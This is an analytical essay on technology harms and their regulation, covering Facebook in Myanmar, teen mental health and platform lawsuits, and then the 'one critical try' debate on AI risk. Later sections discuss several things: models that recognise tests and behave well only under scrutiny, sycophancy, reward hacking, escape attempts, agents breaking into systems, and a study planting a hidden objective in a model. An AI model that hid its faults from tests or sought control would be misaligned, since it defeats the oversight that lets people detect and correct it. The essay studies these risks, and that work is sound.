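Software companies mostly avoided liability through their licence terms. American social media companies have broader protection under a law Congress passed in 1996. The harms people blame on them, such as ethnic violence and teenage depression, have many other possible causes, so it is harder to tell what the technology caused than it is after a cyberattack.

### The liability shield of 1996

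Two court rulings on early online services led to the law. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because it did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for an anonymous message accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, because Prodigy removed offensive messages and so resembled a publisher. Under these rulings, a company could protect itself from liability by not reviewing what it carried.

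Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wanted to end this penalty for moderating. Under their provision, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The service may also in good faith remove material it considers objectionable. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright claims, and in 2018 Congress withdrew it for some claims about sex trafficking.

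Courts read the law broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company, but new advertisements kept appearing. An appeals court dismissed his lawsuit in 1997. It reasoned that if a complaint could make companies liable, they would delete whatever anybody complained about. The argument is serious, but the ruling also meant that victims could not sue a company for ignoring a harm it knew about.

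Lawsuits had helped to correct other products by making manufacturers pay damages and hand over internal documents. Section 230 often ended cases before either happened. The US Constitution also protects most hateful or upsetting speech, so many plaintiffs would have lost even without Section 230.

### Myanmar

Hardly anyone in Myanmar used the internet in 2011. Cheap SIM cards then arrived, along with cheap phones that often had Facebook installed, and by 2018 about 20 million people there used Facebook. Nationalist monks and army officers used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

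A United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission did not measure how much of the violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent study of that question. It also regretted that Facebook had not provided figures on hate speech in the country. BSR, a consultancy that Facebook hired to review its conduct, also said nobody fully understood the link between posts and violence. Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

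Facebook had received warnings for years. In November 2013 an Australian journalist, Aela Callan, told a senior executive about hate speech in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. A Reuters investigation found that in early 2015 the company had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. As late as 2018, its automatic translation turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. Facebook removed the army chief's account in August 2018, on the day the UN mission announced its findings. That was almost five years after Callan's warning and a year after the mass expulsions began. By the end of 2018 the company had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

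Germany provides better evidence that online hatred can lead to violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. The pattern disappeared during internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that the platform contributed to the attacks. In Myanmar, however, soldiers acting under orders did much of the killing, so the German result cannot show how many people there would have lived if Facebook had acted sooner.

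### The dispute over adolescents

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of a recent rise in mental illness among teenagers. The timing fits his argument, since teenagers moved to smartphones and Instagram in the first half of the 2010s. In the US government's national survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 29% in 2021. Haidt thinks that smartphones and social media reduced teenagers' sleep and time with friends, and that girls suffered more because they spent more time on platforms that encourage them to compare their looks. He also argues that families cannot easily solve the problem one at a time, because a child who gives up social media alone may lose touch with friends. He wants children to stay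 off social media until they are 16.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that Haidt's claim of an epidemic caused by technology was "not supported by science". She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed associations. Some of these probably arose because unhappy teenagers use social media more. She also pointed to other possible causes, including poverty, violence and discrimination.

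In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can find almost any result in such data if they choose freely among the thousands of reasonable ways to analyse it, so Orben and Przybylski ran every analysis they considered defensible. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and eating potatoes was almost as strongly associated with lower well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined social media with television and girls with boys, which could hide a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

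A small share of the variation can also correspond to a sizeable difference in risk. Suppose that half of a group of girls are heavy users, and that 20% of them are depressed compared with 10% of the light users. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use accounts for only about 2% of the variation in depression. If it accounted for 0.4%, the rates would be about 17% and 13%. These examples illustrate the statistic and are not evidence that social media caused the difference.

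Studies that follow the same children over time partly support both sides. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that British girls who used social media more at 11 to 13, and boys who did so at 14 and 15, were slightly less satisfied with life a year later. But less satisfied children also later used social media more. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported that when American children in early adolescence increased their use, their depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year. Rising symptoms did not predict greater use, which weakens the idea that unhappiness explains the whole association. Something else in a child's life could still cause both.

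### Experiments

Facebook's early expansion created a natural experiment because the site opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. Because a whole campus usually joined at about the same time, the comparison includes effects on students who stayed off Facebook or felt left out.

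Hunt Allcott and colleagues instead paid users to deactivate their accounts. They ran their first experiment before the 2018 US elections. A much larger one, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and compared those who deactivated for six weeks with those who deactivated for one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another.

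| Study | What happened | Effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues (2022) | Facebook opened to a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Users left Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Users left Facebook for six weeks | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Users left Instagram for six weeks | 0.04 better |

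All four effects are in the direction Haidt predicts, but they are too small to explain most of the rise in depression. If distress follows a bell curve and doctors diagnose depression above a fixed point on it, the average would have to shift by about 0.62 standard deviations to raise the share of depressed girls from 12% to 29%. The effect of Facebook's arrival was about a seventh of that. This calculation is rough because none of the studies included young teenagers and Facebook in 2005 had no endless video feed. Better screening also accounts for some of the recorded rise. The evidence fits a modest harm from social media better than it fits no harm or an epidemic caused mainly by social media.

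Paying individuals to leave a platform cannot test Haidt's trap, because their friends stay on it. When Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students to value TikTok, the students on average wanted $59 to leave for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. People can therefore keep using a product that they would prefer nobody had. These answers do not show whether TikTok had harmed the students' health.

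### Why transport became safer

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that transport became safer and social media did not because harm is hard to attribute to social media and because societies have had more than a century to develop standards for transport. They also mention competition, since TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations.

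Harm from social media is hard to attribute, which explains fairly well why its effect on teenagers is disputed. A doctor can tell that a crash broke someone's leg, but not whether a depressed girl would have been well without Instagram. This difficulty explains Facebook's slow response in Myanmar less well. Two people were clearly too few to review posts in Burmese for a country of more than 50 million, even if nobody knew how many deaths Facebook had caused. The company could have hired more reviewers in 2014 at little cost, but it had little financial or legal reason to hurry.

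Attribution is also harder when the company controls the evidence. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, ran a study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and says the method was flawed. The makers of leaded petrol had similar control over research on lead.

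The argument about time has some force. Facebook turned 22 in 2026. When the Model T was 22, in 1930, the first federal safety standards for American cars were still 38 years away. But time alone did not make cars safer, since officials spent much of it blaming drivers. Car researchers also had counts of deaths and a product that changed slowly enough to study, while a social media company can alter its feed every week. Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that studies of technology often finish after the product has changed. They proposed that regulators act on less evidence when a harm looks serious, as they sometimes do with toxic chemicals. Orben supports this even though her own work is a main source of doubt about large effects.

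### Lawsuits in the United States

American plaintiffs eventually found a way around Section 230 by suing over the design of a product instead of the posts on it. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash.

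A 20-year-old Californian named Kaley used a similar argument about features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury awarded her $6 million in total (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses*). Meta replied that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed. The jury had to decide only whether the platforms had probably harmed one woman, so its verdict provides little evidence about their effect on teenagers in general.

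The threat of thousands more cases has already changed the product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to about $17 billion. According to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026), the terms for users under 18 include a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check whether the features work. Meta will pay roughly $5 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt equivalent features and make matching payments, which gives the states a reason to press those companies too.

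States can also sue over a company's own statements. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

### Rules in Europe and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. They must assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Platforms that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the European Commission opened an investigation. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X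 €120 million for misleading verification badges, poor records of advertising and obstructing researchers. Nobody has yet shown that the law has improved users' health, though access to data should make that easier to study.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires companies to reduce the risk from illegal material and from content that harms children. The measured results so far mostly concern pornography. After strict age checks began in July 2025, British visits to Pornhub fell by almost half in two weeks, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Use of VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country, roughly doubled at first, so part of the fall was probably due to people getting round the checks.

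Australia went further by requiring platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first months, but Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans* points out that one child may have several accounts.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the Australian regulator's survey of families before the law and three months after it, gives a better measure. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. Meanwhile, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose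 from 23% to 33%. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents separately and also found little change in use.

These results are better evidence about enforcement than about Haidt's theory. Children can still watch many platforms without an account, and 81.5% of them were using social media three months after the law began, compared with 85.9% before it, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*. If each child who stopped gained 0.09 standard deviations of well-being, the largest effect in the experiments, the average for all children would rise by only about 0.004 standard deviations, far too little to detect in a survey of roughly 1,000 families.

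Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, blames the companies and expects the regulator to take five platforms to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Opponents have challenged the law in the High Court, arguing that it restricts political communication.

In November 2026 the Australian parliament also passed a law requiring online services to prevent foreseeable harm, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026) reports that people harmed by a breach will be able to sue, alone or as a group, and will rarely have to pay the company's legal costs if they lose. The duty will start 12 months after royal assent, which the law had not yet received in early December.

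## The argument that some failures allow no second try

Facebook acted too late in Myanmar, but people could still investigate the company afterwards, sue it and change its product. The one-try argument concerns failures that would leave nobody able to do those things. Its defenders word it differently, but most versions rest on five premises:

1. A powerful enough technology could fail so badly that people would never recover.
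2. Nobody can learn from a failure like that, so the technology has to be safe the first time such a failure is possible.
3. If people can build the technology, somebody will.
4. Experience with weaker versions will not show people how to make the dangerous version safe.
5. Smaller disasters will not make people stop in time.

If all five premises are true, people cannot make the technology safe by releasing it and correcting their mistakes. They need some other reason to trust it before anyone builds it, or a way to stop everyone from building it, which would make the third premise false. Hardly anybody disputes the second premise, and even Wildavsky accepted that trial and error requires survivors, so the disagreement is about the other four.

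### Failures without recovery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a danger existential if it could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve. People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and reactor explosions because these have happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom wrote that waiting, limiting the damage and learning from experience is "unworkable" for existential dangers.

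Nick Bostrom counted the first atomic test as the first existential risk that people created, although physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. In his view, people face a risk whenever their evidence does not rule out disaster, because they have only that evidence to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative because it may turn out to be zero, and they want governments to reduce the uncertainty first. Research can sometimes come before the decision, as when the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated before the test whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The two positions conflict only when a decision cannot wait for the research.

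The sociologist Steve Fuller rejects the first premise. Writing for the IEET, a think tank that promotes the use of technology to enhance people, he argued that humans lack the power to annihilate themselves and can recover from their mistakes. He thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. That may be true, but as with nuclear war, survival so far is only weak evidence for it.

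Other critics think Bostrom's definition is too narrow. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that it leaves out disasters that cause suffering across the planet without ending humanity. Bostrom used a lower threshold of harm in his later work on dangerous inventions.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

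His main example starts with Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed physics departments, the students it expelled would try to work out the reason. After explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments might ban glass and batteries and search people's homes, but some people would keep hidden supplies.

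Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes". Unlike in an extinction, people would survive the first explosion and soon know exactly what had caused it, but they would still have no way to fix the problem.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies first change in important ways. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The necessary changes concern three features of the present world: states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

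He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the total is devastating | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
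| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

Persuasion would do little against the first type. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose there are 10,000, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If governments reformed half of these people, the chance that enough remained would fall only from 100% to log(5,000)/log(10,000), or about 92%. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

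He concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within countries and a global authority that could compel states. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would review what it flagged and could send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

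Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building such a system. It would take years to set up, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits this would make oppression more likely. He also warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. By his 2002 definition, that could be an existential disaster, so the remedy might also allow only one try.

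Bostrom does not claim that the benefits of surveillance outweigh these dangers. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

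### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that could go well beyond human ones. He wrote that developers must get alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) right on the "first critical try". This is the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if alignment has failed. They can study weaker systems beforehand, but they would not survive a failure on the critical try to learn from it.

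Yudkowsky thinks people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they could go back and start again after each disaster.

He also argues that careful developers cannot solve the problem by holding back. He estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Restraint by the leaders therefore only delays the danger, unless progress in both computer chips and software stops everywhere. Bostrom illustrates the same pressure with a variation on the first atomic test. Suppose physicists had found a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten years to find out for certain. They would have wanted to wait, but the fear that Hitler would not wait might have persuaded them to go ahead.

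Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair after launch. But some first tries in space succeed. In 2012 NASA successfully lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage, although engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth.

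They could test the parts separately and knew enough physics to calculate how the parts would behave together. AI developers have no comparable theory of the systems they train. The one-try argument is strongest when people can't experiment and have no theory good enough to replace experiments.

### Lessons from weaker systems

Yudkowsky distrusts early experience mainly because of how developers train AI. They let a model act, judge the results and adjust the model when the results are bad. They cannot do this after an action that kills them, so they have to train the model where its mistakes are harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to very different conditions. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in powerful systems, and others to return after developers think they have fixed them.

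In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky uses deception to illustrate the difficulty. If a system advanced enough to deceive its developers appears about halfway through the sequence in which alignment problems emerge, roughly half the problems would appear only after systems could hide them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but they would have to predict the right problems, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked in a more powerful system.

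The comparison with aircraft fails here because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. De Havilland's fatigue test on the Comet was misleading, but the metal could not detect that it was being tested, so investigators could trust the result once they had a better test.

Ordinary products can also be designed to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, but on the road some produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers helped to expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas the worry with AI is that training could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

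Even occasional realistic tests could be very effective at exposing a deceptive model. Suppose that such a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and that it takes 1,000 tests. If it recognises them all, it will pass them all, as an honest model would, so the results cannot distinguish the two. If it fails to recognise one test in 100, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 1,000 is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Yudkowsky replies that some misbehaviour may appear only when a system has a real opportunity to seize control, and that nobody can safely offer it one.

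Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly gradually, which should let developers meet milder versions of many problems first. For example, they can already study reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

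Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than Christiano's objection suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather information from weaker systems, but the two disagree about how much of that information will still apply to a dangerous one. Even if AI improves gradually, the harm it causes may increase suddenly. Christiano thinks developers will have opportunities to detect the danger before that happens.

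In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from how organisations adopt technology. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They would not put it in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable at simpler jobs.

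This is a good answer to the fear that an AI system will disastrously misunderstand an instruction. It is less convincing about a system that behaves well until it has enough power, because that system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to detect such deception, and they want other safeguards in case detection fails. They also assume that people decide how much access a system gets, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

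Their own example of a medical tool shows both the value of staged use and its limits. The software company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Researchers didn't have to foresee this mistake, because they could compare the predictions with what happened to patients. They couldn't make that comparison if the first failure in use killed everyone.

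### Would people act on a warning?

Weaker systems could also help by frightening people into acting. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a limited AI disaster might happen first but doubt that people would make good use of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can learn from a disaster only if they already understand the system fairly well. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency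 to flatter and agree with its users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

They also expect the warnings to be unclear, because the harm AI systems do would not grow in proportion to their capability. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence might make a clumsy attempt to escape in a laboratory, which people could dismiss as artificial. By the time a later system made a better attempt, such attempts would be old news. People might draw the wrong lesson even from a major disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they needed to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next one.

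Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but they think the possibility alone should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. They wrote in 2025 that such research continued largely unrestricted, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The example is evidence that governments fail to act on ambiguous warnings, but weaker evidence that they would ignore clear ones.

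Older disasters also suggest that a failure is easier to learn from when its cause is clear. Congress required safety evidence for new drugs the year after the sulfanilamide deaths, when everyone knew which product had killed the patients. In 1954 BOAC resumed Comet flights too soon, before anyone knew why one of the planes had broken up near Elba. But a clear warning is not always enough, since the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for seven years after one crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

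The response to a disaster also depends on preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 2001, and used the attacks as a reason to do so although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. An AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban if enough officials already wanted one. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's reaction to the warning signs so far as more or less a "collective shrug". That description is now out of date, because developers paused some training after the incidents of 2026, but the pause does not mean they have found the cause.

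### Safety work that postpones failure

If people learn from small failures, preventing those failures takes away a chance to learn. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this point to argue against many safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her could mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

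They argue that AI may be in the same position. Suppose that AI will certainly cause a disaster eventually, that a more powerful AI would cause a worse one, and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it happens. Those measures would then make the expected outcome worse, so people should not adopt them. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them does not make them more dangerous over time.

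The argument depends mostly on assuming that failure is certain. Suppose that an AI disaster today would kill 10,000 people and that the potential toll doubles every year. A measure that delays the disaster by three years raises the toll to 80,000. But if the measure also has a chance q of preventing the disaster, the expected toll is 80,000 × (1 − q), which is below 10,000 only if q is more than 87.5%. If the potential toll grows by 10% a year instead, q needs to be only about 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is strong when danger grows quickly and safety measures rarely solve the problem for good.

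Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They say that every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, and that making something almost perfectly safe is much harder than causing damage. AI might strengthen safeguards as well as threats, but if the threats got ahead even briefly, the result could be a disaster.

Another reply is to reduce the harm a failure causes, for example by limiting what a failing system can damage. Proponents of the argument think the same weaknesses would affect these measures, and point out that nobody can bring back the dead. But they concede that some measures both make failure less likely and reduce its harm. For example, handles fixed to a cliff would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped.

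Others reply that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. For example, a terrorist might plan to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they should, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the police should save the village, but doubt that AI disasters are as independent as these attacks, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

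That answer fits badly with what they say about learning. When a critic suggests that people could learn from the first failure, they reply that safety measures that make one climb worse will make every climb worse. This reply treats each climb as separate, but learning from one fall changes the next climb. In aviation, engineers improved safety while building larger aircraft, and the risk to each passenger still fell greatly.

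The argument is more persuasive against safety training that hides a fault without removing it. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI developers of this kind of training, which delays the first visible failure while the system becomes more powerful. Tests that expose faults early reveal failures while the system is still less powerful.

### The premise that matters most

The dispute depends mainly on the fourth premise, that experience with weaker systems will not show people how to make a dangerous one safe. If that experience carries over, developers can practise on weak systems and approach the critical try much as NASA approached the Mars landing. If it does not, many successful releases offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will gain enough power to cause an unrecoverable disaster, but part of their reason is that people will notice unreliable systems while the stakes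 are low.

Researchers can test parts of this premise by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams of investigators discovered it, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The premise would be weaker if investigators kept succeeding as models became more capable, and stronger if methods that worked on one generation of models often failed on the next.

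Before training each new model, developers could also publish their predictions of how it will fail. Surprises would suggest that they do not understand how problems change as models improve. Accurate predictions would be only partly reassuring. Even if safety methods carried over from one generation to the next ten times in a row, that record would be compatible with a chance of failure at each step of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, by the same method as for the 77 years without nuclear war. Even that limit holds only if the step to a system able to take control is like the ten before it, which Yudkowsky denies.

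## Iterative deployment of AI and the case for resilience

AI developers have gained much of their experience with weaker systems by releasing them to the public. OpenAI first did this in planned stages in 2019 and later made gradual release a central part of its approach to safety.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not publish the full model, because people might use it maliciously, for example to produce fake news or spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead.

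That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. According to MIT Technology Review, the company switched to what it called a "staged release" only in May, after the first announcement. It wanted to study the risks of each version before releasing a more capable one.

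Outsiders did much of the research, and OpenAI summarised their results in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full model, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. The company found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already public.

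A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose the model writes 1% of the posts on a website, and the detector misjudges 5% of posts, whoever wrote them. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 that the model wrote and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI accepted that moderators would need other evidence as well.

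The delay also had less effect as other developers caught up. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 of computing. By November other organisations had published larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. But GPT-2 did little harm, so nobody learned from the example whether OpenAI would have stopped if an early version had proved dangerous.

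### Gradual release as a general method

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so the company could still correct the model or cut off a customer who misused it.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems. People and governments would see the benefits and harms for themselves, and could write rules while the stakes were fairly low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without practical experience. OpenAI answered the one-try argument by saying that experience with weaker versions would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations.

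OpenAI based iterative deployment on the expectation that AGI would come through a series of steadily more useful systems. In its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it had once expected a sudden leap instead. Developers preparing for a leap could only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2.

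Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2, disputed this history. He said that the release already followed the method OpenAI now recommended, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The record from May 2019 onwards supports him, but in February of that year OpenAI had withheld the full model without publishing a release schedule. The dispute matters because OpenAI's version makes caution look like a mistake the company has outgrown.

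Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases new versions often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would change so little from one to the next. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected that the public would encounter harmful behaviour before developers had fixed it.

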